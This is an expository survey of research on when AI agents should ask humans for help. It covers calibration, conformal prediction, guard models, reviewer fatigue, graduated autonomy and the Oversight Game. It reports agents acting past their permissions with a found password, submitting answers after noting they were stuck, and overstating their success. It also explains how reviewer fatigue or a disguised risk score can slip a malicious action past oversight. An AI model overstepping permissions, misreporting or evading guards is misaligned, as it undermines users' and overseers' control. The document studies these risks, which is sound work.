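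In one example, somebody tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. The language model first writes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The program then presents all five to the model as a lettered multiple-choice question and reads the probability the model assigns to each letter. It compares letters rather than whole sentences because a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length.

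The program can't assume these probabilities are accurate, because a model may assign 0.9 to answers that are right only 60% of the time. A model is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that claims made at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. KnowNo uses conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed over decades, according to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021). The method finds a threshold that works even if the model is badly calibrated.

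### How the threshold works

The designer collects $N$ cases like those the robot will face, and a person marks the right option in each. Each case gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option, so a high score means that the model did badly. The designer chooses an acceptable error rate $e$ and sorts the scores from smallest to largest. The threshold $q$ is the score in position

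$$\lceil (N+1)(1-e) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. In a new case, the program keeps every option with a probability of at least $1-q$. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks.

With 99 calibration cases and $e = 0.1$, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so $q$ is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, options with a probability of at least 0.3 stay. Suppose the model gives three options probabilities of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. Two of them stay, so the robot asks which one the user wants. If the probabilities are instead 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, only the first option stays, so the robot acts on it.

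The 90th position comes from a counting argument. If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of landing in the first 90, in which case the right option is kept. The argument doesn't require a good model. A worse model gets higher scores on the calibration cases, which raises $q$, keeps more options and makes the robot ask more often.

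When KnowNo asks for help, the human picks the right option from those that remain, or stops the robot if the right option isn't among them. The robot therefore fails only when KnowNo has removed the right option, which happens in at most 10% of cases.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee requires new cases to resemble the calibration cases, so it does not cover a robot that was calibrated in tidy kitchens and then used in a messy one. Ren and colleagues also assume that the text given to the model describes the scene correctly, that the robot can physically do what it plans, and that the human always answers correctly. The last assumption sets $d$ to 1 in the act-or-ask rule.

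Even when all of this holds, the 90% is an average over all cases. A robot could be right every time in four-fifths of its cases and half the time in the rest. *A Gentle Introduction* points out that it is generally impossible to guarantee that rate for each kind of case separately.

The average also combines the cases where the robot asks for help with those where it acts alone. If the robot asks in half of all cases and always keeps the right option among its choices when it does, all the errors occur in the other half. Its unsupervised actions could then be wrong one time in five, although the user asked for an error rate of one in ten. The rule also treats all errors as equally bad, so putting an apple in the wrong bin counts the same as putting a metal bowl in the microwave.

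Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on real robots with PaLM-2L, a Google model from 2023. They compared KnowNo with a simpler rule that adds up the probabilities of the most likely options until they reach a set total. To make the comparison fair, they adjusted the simpler rule so that it planned correctly as often as KnowNo did in simulation.

| Robot task | Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
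|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food (target 75%) | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| | Simpler rule | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen jobs (target 85%) | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of jobs |
| | Simpler rule | 87% | 75% | 81% of jobs |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met its planning targets with fewer questions than the simpler rule, but it still asked often. In the sorting task, with only three toys, it asked for help at least once in 92% of trials. When Ren and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on the kitchen jobs without running the robot, the model was strongly biased towards options D and E. KnowNo still planned correctly 87% of the time, but it had to ask in 86% of cases. The number of questions needed to meet the user's chosen error rate therefore depends on the model.

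### Fifty steps in a row

An agent that repairs software may take fifty steps or more. If each step succeeds 98% of the time, independently of the others, all fifty succeed with probability $0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$. An agent can therefore be rightly confident about every step and still fail to complete the repair most of the time.

However, the steps are not independent, because each action changes what comes next. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses a coin toss to show why this matters. If both steps of a task succeed only when the same coin toss lands heads, a confidence of 50% is calibrated for each step. Multiplying the two gives 25%, but the task succeeds half the time. If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, 50% is still right for each step, but the task never succeeds.

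The same thing can happen with the fifty steps, each of which succeeds 98% of the time. If all the failures occur in the same 2% of runs, 98% of runs succeed. If every run instead contains exactly one failure, equally likely to be at any step, no run succeeds. Perfect calibration at each step is therefore compatible with any overall success rate from 0% to 98%.

Lin and colleagues measured the dependence in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. Successful steps tended to occur together, so multiplying the success rates of individual steps underestimated the success rate of the whole task. Agents can also recover from some errors, for instance by correcting a mistyped command, so a task can succeed even if a step fails. Both effects suggest that 36% is too pessimistic. But Mao's thesis proposal, *When Does an Agent Know It Is Lost?* (2026), describes how a confidently wrong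 action early on can produce a misleading result that makes the next step look more certain than it is.

The counting argument behind conformal prediction also fails within a run, because the steps are not independent draws from the same distribution. Ren and colleagues avoided this problem by treating a whole sequence as one case. They scored each calibration sequence by the lowest probability the model gave to the right option at any step, then used the resulting threshold at every step of a new run.

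This preserves the guarantee, but someone has to mark the right options along each calibration sequence. Marking 400 short tabletop sequences took about four hours. It would be much harder for a coding agent, which can write any command at each step and often has many good ways to proceed.

### Agents that expect to succeed

Researchers have therefore looked for a single confidence estimate for the whole run, most obviously by asking the agent itself. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. Asking the agent to look for bugs in the work gave the best-calibrated estimates.

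A common measure of this problem is the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and success across the groups. A perfect score is 0. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports errors between 0.24 and 0.66 for GPT-5.1 on five benchmarks, and the model was overconfident on all of them. Prompting agents to track their uncertainty in more detail also lowered their average success rate across five models from 28.6% to 27.0%.

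Overconfidence is easier to fix than confidence that doesn't separate successful runs from failed ones. If an agent reports 77% confidence on every run but succeeds on 31%, a designer can replace each 77% with 31%. The agent is then perfectly calibrated, but its confidence still doesn't show which runs need a human. Its confidence must also be lower on runs that fail than on runs that succeed. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen successful run has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failed one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

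*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu et al., 2026) measured how AUROC changes over a run. It gave five open-weight models difficult research questions, most of which required long web searches, and asked them to state their confidence at every step. At the end of a run, stated confidence separated success from failure well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any of the measures based on the model's word probabilities exceeded 0.60, and all of them were still below 0.70 when the run was 90% complete.

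Li and colleagues attribute this to agents changing direction. In one run, an agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It searched for ambassadors with 70% confidence, then for Nobel laureates with 60%. Its confidence was lowest, at 55%, on the search that combined the clues and led to the answer. Agents changed direction at least once in 87% of runs on the benchmark this question comes from. The early confidence figures seem to describe the agent's line of search at the time, which it may soon abandon.

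An alarm based on these early confidence figures is nearly useless. If a program flags every run whose confidence is below 90% at the halfway point, it catches 96% of failures, but that is because it flags almost every run. Of the flagged runs, 64% fail, which is barely above the average failure rate. At the end of a run, the same threshold catches 76% of failures, and 88% of the flagged runs fail.

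For research tasks, Li and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish and starting again if its final confidence is low. This gave more correct answers than having the agent stop and rethink partway through, for a similar number of steps. Starting again works here because searching the web leaves nothing to clean up. An agent that has emailed a customer the wrong invoice can't undo that by starting again, and low confidence in its final report comes too late to prevent the mistake.

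Early confidence is more informative for agents that change their environment. On 89 command-line tasks, confidence at the halfway point had an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78 for three of the models. These agents also changed direction less often, perhaps because undoing earlier work is difficult. Even at 0.78, when a failed run is compared with a successful one, the failed run scores at least as high more than a fifth of the time.

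### Training an agent to predict failure

Training can improve these figures. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small open model, with 7 billion parameters, to state at each step the probability that the whole attempt would succeed. If the stated confidence is $c$, and $Y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the reward for confidence is

$$1-(c-Y)^2.$$

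The model's average reward is highest when it states the true probability of success. If an attempt has a 30% chance of success, the average reward is 0.79 for a stated confidence of 0.3 and 0.54 for 0.8. In ALFWorld, this training, with an added term that discouraged clustered or extreme confidence values, cut the calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without lowering the success rate.

The improvement came mostly from recognising hard tasks. From its first step, the trained agent could predict which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much worse at distinguishing good and bad attempts at the same task. Such an agent could help a program decide which tasks to give to a human from the start, but would be less useful for deciding when to interrupt. Kaddour and colleagues similarly found that estimates made before a task tended to separate success from failure better than a standard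 review afterwards, though the difference was not always significant.

Simple baselines can also match or beat an agent's confidence. On recorded ALFWorld runs, Hathidara's trained confidence had an AUROC of 0.68, while a predictor that used only the step number and output length reached 0.79. Lin and colleagues found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Counting steps may therefore provide much of the same warning without asking the agent anything. When Hathidara removed the effects of step number and output length, the trained confidence still carried some information, but the untrained confidence carried almost none.

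Researchers also disagree about how to combine the confidence figures from a run. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) considers the last figure, the lowest and the average. KnowNo's rule for sequences corresponds to the lowest, while Li and colleagues found that the last figure best separated success from failure in finished runs. Halfway through a run, taking the lowest figure so far raised AUROC only from 0.60 to 0.62. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) instead estimates confidence from the entire record of a run, including the probabilities of the words the model wrote.

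### Do agents ask when they should?

An agent may be unsure because a task is hard or because the user left something out, and asking a question helps mainly in the second case. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues at Scale AI (2026), tests whether agents notice missing information. The researchers took 300 programming and database tasks and removed or obscured information that the agent needed. The tasks contain 1,131 of these gaps, called blockers. In one, the user wants to count "quick pit stops" in racing data but doesn't say how short a stop must be to count as quick.

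The agent can call a tool named ask_human. Behind it is another language model, which reveals the missing information if the question targets a gap and otherwise replies that the question is irrelevant. Trinh and colleagues score the questions by recall, the share of gaps that the agent resolves, and precision, the share of its questions that are relevant. Their main score, Ask-F1, is the harmonic mean of the two:

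$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

This score penalises agents that ask about everything. An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has 80% recall but only 8% precision, and scores 14.5%.

The table shows how often four models from late 2025 or early 2026 solved a task in at least one of three attempts, when they had all the information and when they had to ask for what was missing.

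| Model | Database: all information | Database: had to ask | Gaps resolved | Software: all information | Software: had to ask | Gaps resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 67% | 2% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 67% | 1% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 85% | 5% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 69% | 9% | 35% |

The models could do most of the tasks when they had the information, so the drop comes from failing to get it. The all-or-nothing scoring also makes the drop larger, because an agent must resolve every gap to pass. If an agent has an independent 61% chance of finding each of four gaps, it finds all four in only 14% of attempts.

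The models also failed in different ways. The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing and carried on with wrong assumptions. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed more often but didn't always act on it. In 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted an answer anyway. A program that waits for such an agent to call the tool will miss uncertainty the agent has already expressed.

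Asking everything at the start would not have solved the problem, because an agent often has to start work before it can see that an instruction is incomplete. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the database tasks but not explore the databases, it found 11% of the gaps instead of 61%. By contrast, an agent may recognise a hard task immediately, as in Hathidara's result, where the agent could judge its chances from the first step. According to *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), the main benchmarks for long tasks do not vary when an agent gets its clarification, so they provide little evidence about how much harm asking late does.

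Trinh and colleagues then trained an open model with 32 billion parameters to ask better questions. The model gained 0.3 points for each relevant question and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and it received a further reward at the end for the share of gaps it had found. Precision, recall and the pass rate all improved on tasks held out from training. Training on database tasks also helped with software tasks, and vice versa.

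Under the rewards for single questions, asking a question with a probability $r$ of being relevant has a positive expected reward when $0.3r > 0.1(1-r)$, that is, when $r$ exceeds 25%. The threshold is lower once the final reward is included. This may suit a simulated human who answers instantly and correctly, but a user with other work to do might want a higher threshold. Every task in the benchmark also has at least three gaps, so a model trained on it may learn to expect gaps in instructions that are already complete.

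### Sure how, but not allowed to

With all these methods, the agent asks for help when it doubts that it will succeed, but an agent can be sure how to do something it was never permitted to do. For example, an agent that needs data from a locked server might find an administrator's password in a configuration file. It may be 99% confident, correctly, that the password will work. If it has to ask only when its confidence is below 90%, it can log in without asking. As agents improve, they will have good reason to be confident more often, so under such a rule they will ask less often, even about actions the user has not permitted.

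*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) treats capability and authority as separate, so having a tool doesn't imply permission to use it. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) proposes checking fixed permissions before confidence, so the system refuses a forbidden request however high the confidence is. If the request is permitted, the system asks for clarification when confidence is low, prepares a draft or a trial run when confidence is medium, and lets the agent act within set limits when confidence is high and risk is low. The middle option resembles Horvitz's calendar program, which did less when it was unsure.

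Fixed permissions can't settle every case, because users rarely spell out what they permit. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) distinguishes whether an action would follow the rules from whether it would do what the user wanted. A program can often check the first but only estimate the second, and the paper objects to calling both "verified".

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) offers a test that doesn't depend on the agent's confidence. When a user asks an agent to cancel "my reservation", the request assumes that there is only one. The agent may cancel it if it has seen that this is true, for example because a complete search returned a single reservation. If it finds two, it must ask which one the user means, or tell the user about the second while the cancellation can still be undone. The paper cites a similar principle in the law governing people who act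 for others, under which an agent who should realise that an instruction has conflicting interpretations ordinarily has no authority to act on it.

A designer could apply conformal prediction to permission by collecting requests, recording what each user had authorised and calibrating on those records. With $e = 0.1$, the guarantee would allow the agent to misjudge what the user had authorised in up to one request in ten. That may be acceptable for calendar entries, but not for passwords or other people's files.

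## Systems that ration requests to a human

Deleting somebody else's file can be routine, doubtful or malicious, depending on who owns it and why the user wants it deleted. Most guard models return only two labels, safe or unsafe. *SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) describes one trained to return three: execute, ask or refuse.

An "unsafe" label covers both a file deletion that the user may well want and an attempt to steal a password, so the program has to treat them alike. If it asks the user about every unsafe action, somebody in a hurry may approve the theft. If it blocks every unsafe action, the user can't get the file deleted. Chen and colleagues argue that labeling actions only as safe or unsafe merges two decisions: whether an action is harmful in itself and whether it suits this user's situation. Only the second needs the user's input, and asking about the theft wastes the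 user's time because no answer would make it acceptable.

They sorted actions into fourteen patterns:

| Answer | Patterns |
|---|---|
| Execute | Reading; one small, contained change; a change whose target earlier steps have settled; a routine rename |
| Ask | A missing detail; unclear authority; one irreversible, high-impact action; several matching targets; an unchecked assumption about the current state |
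| Refuse | Leaking data; destroying audit evidence; stealing credentials; harming a named person; disabling a service |

### One deletion request

In an invented example, a user tells an agent to delete the old budget from a shared folder. The agent first proposes to list the folder's contents. Before the program runs that action, the guard receives the user's request, the steps so far, the proposed action and any stored notes about the user's preferences. Listing files changes nothing, so under its rules the guard should return "execute".

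The list contains two old budgets, and the agent proposes to delete the signed one. Both match the request, so the guard should ask the user, and it writes a question along with its answer.

The guard gives each answer a probability. Say it gives 0.30 to execute, 0.66 to ask and 0.04 to refuse. If refuse were the most likely, the program would block the deletion. Otherwise the program compares the other two:

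$$q = \frac{p_{\text{execute}}}{p_{\text{execute}} + p_{\text{ask}}} = \frac{0.30}{0.96} \approx 0.31,$$

and executes only if $q$ reaches a threshold. Chen and colleagues used 0.68 for their main results, so here the program asks. A designer can move the threshold without retraining the guard, but no threshold can turn a refusal into one of the other answers.

Small changes to the case change the right answer. The guard should execute if a stored note shows that the user has already approved deleting both files, but refuse if the user wants to delete the file to hide it from auditors. In two similar published cases, the guard asked before deleting an email alias that nobody had confirmed was dormant, and refused to cancel an invoice that the user wanted to hide from a report.

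Horvitz's rule for when to act also applies to this threshold. If the guard's probabilities are calibrated and a wrong execution is $k$ times as bad as an unnecessary question, the best threshold is $k/(k+1)$. A threshold of 0.68 is therefore right when $k$ is about 2, which seems low for deleting a signed budget. If the deletion were 100 times as bad as an unnecessary question, the best threshold would be 0.99.

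Chen and colleagues found that the best threshold was 0.78 for a password manager, 0.50 for a database service and 0.38 for a ticketing system, and concluded that riskier services end up with more cautious thresholds. But they chose each threshold by minimising the sum of the two error rates, which weights both errors equally on every service. The differences therefore come from how the guard's probabilities behave on each service, not from the greater damage that a leaked password can do.

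### Training and results

To collect training data, Chen and colleagues set up nine real office applications, including file sharing, accounting and health records, and filled them with invented content. A language-model agent carried out tasks in them without judging safety. Two other language models then labelled each step using the fourteen patterns. Chen and colleagues settled their disagreements and checked the whole test set, for which they report 92% human agreement. Adding examples from five public benchmarks gave them 7,767 actions for training and 1,436 for testing. They kept one application, the email service Mailu, for a separate test.

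They fine-tuned a small open model, with 4 billion parameters, and compared it with 18 models that had no such training:

| Guard | Correct answers | Asked when it should have executed | Executed when it should have asked | Refused when it should have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFETY SENTRY | 91.0% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.7% | 13.5% | 14.8% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.8% | 8.3% | 27.5% | 52.0% |
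| The same small model before training | 52.0% | 23.0% | 47.0% | 56.1% |

The comparison favours the trained guard because the models that labelled the data had a long list of criteria, while the untrained guards received only a short summary. Part of the gap must therefore reflect the trained guard's familiarity with Chen and colleagues' definitions. On Mailu, which was new to the trained guard as well, its lead over Claude Opus 4.7 shrank from 18 percentage points to 4.5, or nine of 198 actions. It still executed fewer actions that needed a question (7.7% against 20.5%), but it asked more unnecessary questions (16.5% against 11.5%).

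The 5.0% in the table also looks fragile. Chen and colleagues retrained the guard with the same settings for a side experiment, and its accuracy was similar, at 89.5%, but it executed 16% of the actions it should have asked about. Part of the increase may come from the threshold, since a retrained guard could need a different one. In another test, using the agent set-up that had produced the training data, the figure was 14.7%. (The choice of 0.68 is less of a worry. Chen and colleagues picked it on the test set, but a threshold of 0.65, chosen on separate data, gave nearly the same results.)

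The guard's clearest advantage is in using the stored notes. Chen and colleagues made pairs of identical actions in which adding a note changed the right answer. For example, the guard should ask the user about a public link without a password if the user's note requires passwords, but not if the note allows open access to that document. The guard was right 88.4% of the time without the notes and 87.0% with them, while Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 72.5% to 56.5%. However, in a separate test on 100 examples, contradictory or outdated notes lowered the guard's accuracy from 87% to 81%.

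A careful colleague would catch some of the guard's mistakes. In one case, a user passed on a request to make somebody an administrator, with only that person's word that a superior had approved it. The guard gave "execute" a probability of 0.89 and would have asked the user first only if the threshold had been above 0.92. In another, it asked before opening a direct message to an intern, apparently because the user's notes restricted other actions involving the same intern.

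A third case counts as an error only under Chen and colleagues' definitions. A user wanted to forward all-staff email to an outside archive service, and the guard asked when the label was "refuse". A company that had hired the archive service would probably want the guard to ask. The line between asking and refusing is partly a policy choice, and a guard trained on somebody else's policy will enforce it even when the user has a good reason.

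These tests measure whether the guard asks at the right moments, but no human answered the questions. The mix of actions was also unusual, because 34% needed a question and 28% should have been refused. In ordinary work, perhaps ten actions in 1,000 need a question and nearly all the others are harmless. At its published error rates, the guard would ask about 60 questions per 1,000 such actions, and about 50 of them would be unnecessary. It judges each action separately, so its threshold for asking doesn't change with the reviewer's state or the number of questions already asked.

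### A reviewer who tires

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, treats the reviewer's attention as a budget that each question draws on. Turan compares two guards for the same coding agent, one that sends a human five actions a day (Guard A) and one that sends five hundred (Guard B). Guard B's reviewer sees more of what the agent does, but by the three-hundredth request approval fatigue may lead them to let a dangerous action through. Guard A's reviewer has time to read all five requests properly.

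Turan's model gives the chance that a reviewer catches a dangerous action as

$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(r_{\min},\; 1 - s \cdot \max(0,\, \ell - C)\bigr).$$

Here $\ell$ is the request's place in the sequence, $C$ is the reviewer's capacity, $s$ is how much the detection rate falls with each request beyond capacity, and $r_{\min}$ is the lowest detection rate. The formula gives the detection rate $d$ from the act-or-ask rule, but $d$ now depends on how many requests came before. Turan sets $s = 0.02$ and $r_{\min} = 0.2$. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th request. The detection rate then falls steadily to one in five at the 65th request and stays there.

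An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. Suppose the guard escalates 88% of harmless actions. The reviewer sees 44 of them first, so the malicious action is the 45th request:

$$r(45) = 1 - 0.02 \times (45 - 25) = 0.6.$$

The attack succeeds 40% of the time. If the guard escalates only 26% of harmless actions, the malicious action is the 14th request the reviewer sees, and the reviewer catches it. The attacker would need about 100 harmless actions to start tiring the reviewer.

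The calculation assumes that both guards escalate the malicious action. The second guard escalates fewer actions because its threshold is a risk score of 35 out of 100, compared with 10 for the first. An attacker who could disguise the action well enough to score 30 would get it past the second guard without human review, and so would not need to tire the reviewer first.

Turan also ran the model on 125 hand-labelled coding-agent actions, 83 of which needed approval or blocking. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score. Turan then varied the escalation threshold and counted how many dangerous actions would run, either because the guard let them through or because the reviewer missed them.

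| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that run at that share | Dangerous actions that run if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three rows, escalating everything is less safe than escalating about two-thirds. Past that point, the extra requests are mostly harmless and use up the reviewer's attention before a dangerous one arrives. When Turan instead assumed a perfect reviewer and weighted a missed catastrophe 50 times as heavily as a needless question, the best policy was to escalate almost everything.

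Turan says that this is a simulation. No people took part, and Turan assumed the shape of the decline instead of fitting it to data. The model also doesn't account for reviewers recovering from fatigue during breaks.

This result requires a guard that is reasonably good at choosing what to ask about, as well as a reviewer who tires. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions in a day, one of them dangerous, and Guard B escalates all 500. With a capacity of 25, its reviewer catches the dangerous action 27% of the time, averaged over where in the day it falls. Guard A's reviewer catches every dangerous action they see, so Guard A is safer only if its five requests include the dangerous one more than 27% of the time. Five requests picked at random would include it 1% of the time. Fatigue is therefore a weak reason to ask less when the guard is poor at choosing.

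The rule also matters less if reviewers are bad from the start. Turan's exhausted reviewer catches 20% of dangerous actions, more than the about 17% that Anthropic's paid testers caught early in their sessions. If fresh reviewers are that poor, they will miss most of the dangerous actions Guard A escalates. People who get five requests a day may well read them more carefully than testers clicking through a stream of prompts, but neither Turan nor Anthropic measured this.

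Even deciding which actions merit a request to the human is hard. Turan had a language model play three different reviewers and label the 125 actions. The pragmatic reviewer labeled 87 of them safe, and the cautious one 45. Overall agreement was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model told to be cautious will label fewer actions safe, so this is weak evidence of how much real people disagree.

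### Independence that an agent earns

A program can also save a reviewer's time by no longer asking about work that the agent reliably does well. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes a way to decide when to stop asking. It sets the agent's independence separately for each skill, so an agent might answer routine enquiries alone but still need approval for refunds.

An agent first only observes how a professional works. At level L0 it writes drafts in isolation, and a human reviews all of them. At L1 its outputs can take effect once a human approves them. At L2 it acts alone under automatic monitoring, and a human steps in only for exceptions. By the lunch test, the human is in the loop at L1 and on the loop at L2.

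The main evidence for promotion is the correction rate, the share of outputs in a batch that a human had to correct. To rise from L0 to L1 or from L1 to L2, a skill's correction rate must be below a fixed limit and lower than it was three batches earlier. If the system has an automatic quality score, enough outputs must pass that too. A human must then authorise the promotion. Demotion is automatic and happens when the correction rate climbs too high or the agent's inputs become too unfamiliar. It makes sense for promotion to be harder than demotion, since a mistaken promotion may let the agent do damage, while a mistaken demotion adds some unnecessary reviews.

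As written, the formula never promotes an agent with no corrections in either batch, because the agent can't improve on zero. A more serious problem is that at L2 the human looks only at exceptions. Corrections will fall simply because nobody reads most of the outputs, which weakens one of the triggers for demotion when the agent has the most freedom.

Weber and Taneja tested parts of the system in a small pilot, with 40 to 60 prompts per condition. One language model wrote professional advice and another scored it on six qualities, such as whether it gave a clear next step. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 once the system had material describing the professional's methods. It fell to 0.930 when the topic changed and returned to 0.957 when the system switched to another way of generating answers. The six qualities came from the same onboarding process as the material, so some improvement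 was to be expected. The pilot did not test promotion or demotion, the system's central idea.

### Authority that lapses when conditions change

An agent's record may also stop being relevant even though the agent hasn't changed. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* describes ACCA, a framework designed for this problem. The person or organisation responsible for an agent sets a limit on its authority, and a policy specifies what evidence the agent needs for each level of authority below that limit. ACCA then determines how much authority the current evidence supports. Evidence counts only if it is both valid (authentic and not expired) and applicable (gathered under conditions like the present ones).

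The main test uses a simulated trading agent. It starts at autonomy level A3, where it can place live orders of up to 10,000 dollars on its own, under a ceiling of 30,000. The market then enters a state unlike the one in which the agent was evaluated. The evaluation is still valid but no longer applies, so the program lowers the agent to A1, where it can only propose practice orders of up to 1,000 dollars, which need human approval. When the market returns to normal, the program restores the agent's earlier authority.

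People therefore make their decisions in advance, when they set the ceiling and the policy, and the program applies those decisions both when it lowers the agent's autonomy and when it restores it. Recovery in this test needs no new signature, whereas Weber and Taneja require one for every promotion. This means one less request to a human, but also one less chance for someone to notice that the policy is wrong. The outcome depends heavily on the policy. Under a more tolerant one, the same evidence and market change left the agent at A3, with live orders of up to 5,000 dollars.

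Two other tests are relevant to how often such a system has to ask. When the developer changed a dashboard's colour theme, the agent kept its authority and existing authorisations, so the irrelevant change didn't trigger new approval requests. When the agent's authority shrank after it had received permission for an action, the program rejected the old permission before anything reached the simulated broker. An approval can become outdated while an action waits in a queue, even if the person who gave it read the request carefully.

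All of this happened in software tests, with no human reviewers or real trades. The tests show that the program follows its rules, but not that the rules prevent losses. They cover an agent losing and regaining authority, but not losing it for suspicious behavior. They also don't cover an agent gradually gaining authority through good work, which hasn't been tested for the apprentice either.

### A good record from a tired reviewer

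Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a falling correction rate may mean either that the agent has improved or that the reviewer has stopped checking. The same two explanations could apply to the pull-request reviewers who approved more and commented less.

Suppose an agent produces 50 outputs per batch and gets ten wrong each time. Its reviewer catches nine of the wrong outputs in the first batch, seven in the second, four in the third and one in the fourth.

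| Batch | Wrong outputs | Errors the reviewer catches | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 18% |
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 14% |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 8% |
| 4 | 10 | 1 | 2% |

If the limit is 5%, the agent now meets both conditions on the correction rate, although a fifth of its work is still wrong. An automatic quality score might catch this, but the human who has to authorise the promotion might miss it, especially if that person is the tired reviewer looking at the same encouraging figures.

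Like Mitchell and colleagues, Weber and Taneja recommend monitoring reviewers and planting known errors, but their promotion formula includes neither. The formula could easily account for planted errors. If a reviewer catches a share $d$ of them, dividing the correction rate by $d$ estimates the true error rate. In the fourth batch, that is 2% divided by 0.1, or 20%, so the apparent improvement disappears. The estimate will be too low if planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. Reviewing planted errors also uses up part of the attention budget.

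The same problem can arise in ACCA if a policy accepts human approvals as evidence. A tired reviewer's approvals can be authentic, recent and gathered under the right conditions, which makes them valid and applicable, yet provide almost no information about the agent. A careful policy would also require evidence about the reviewer, such as a minimum detection rate on planted errors, before approvals could count towards giving the agent more authority.

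## The Oversight Game, in which agent and human learn when to ask and when to check

A reviewer's habits can also change how the agent behaves. If a human approves every request unread, an agent that is penalized for asking has no reason to ask. And if the agent never asks, the human has no reason to stay alert. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this as a game in which each side learns how to behave from the results.

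"The Oversight Game" starts with a trained agent whose behaviour cannot be changed. In each situation, the agent proposes an action, and a small layer around it chooses to *play*, which means going ahead, or to *ask*. At the same moment, the human chooses to *trust* or to *oversee*, without knowing the layer's choice.

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | The proposed action runs | The proposed action runs |
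| Agent asks | The proposed action runs | The human lets it run, replaces it or shuts the system down |

The human can change what happens in only one of the four combinations, when the agent asks and the human oversees. Overman and Bayati write that human intervention is "always an immediate possibility", but under their rules it is possible only if the agent asks. Interruptions and ordinary permission prompts don't depend on the agent choosing to ask. The game also fails the lunch test, because if the human is absent, the action runs even when the agent has asked.

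Although people normally see a request before they decide how closely to read it, Overman and Bayati have the agent and human choose simultaneously. Their reason is that nobody can watch every step, so in practice people decide in advance when to pay attention.

### A potential that both players share

In a Markov game, several players each pick an action in the current state, and their combined actions determine each player's reward and the probability of reaching each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on how the players reached the current state. In the Oversight Game, the states are the situations that can arise in the agent's task, plus a shutdown state that the players can't leave. A player's *policy* specifies what it does in each state. A player's *value* in a state is the total reward it can expect from then on, with a reward $t$ steps away multiplied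 by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is just below 1.

A Markov *potential* game has one function $\Phi$ of both policies, the potential, that tracks every player's incentives. If one player alone changes policy, that player's value changes by exactly as much as $\Phi$ does. The agent's value $V_A$ and the human's value $V_H$ therefore split into a shared part and a private part:

$$V_A = \Phi(\pi_A, \pi_H) + U_A(\pi_H), \qquad V_H = \Phi(\pi_A, \pi_H) + U_H(\pi_A).$$

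Here $\pi_A$ and $\pi_H$ are the two policies. Neither player can influence its own private part, but the agent can influence the human's.

The main theorem assumes that the game has such a potential. Its other assumption, called "ask-burden", is that $U_H$ does not fall in any state when the agent switches from asking to playing, so the human benefits from questions only through better outcomes. Suppose the agent makes this switch in one state, while the rest of its policy and the human's whole policy stay the same. By the theorem, if the switch does not lower the agent's value from that state, it does not lower the human's value either.

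The agent's gain equals the rise in $\Phi$ because $U_A$ depends only on the human's policy, which has not changed. The human's value changes by the same amount plus the change in $U_H$, which is nonnegative under the ask-burden assumption.

### A game that qualifies and one that does not

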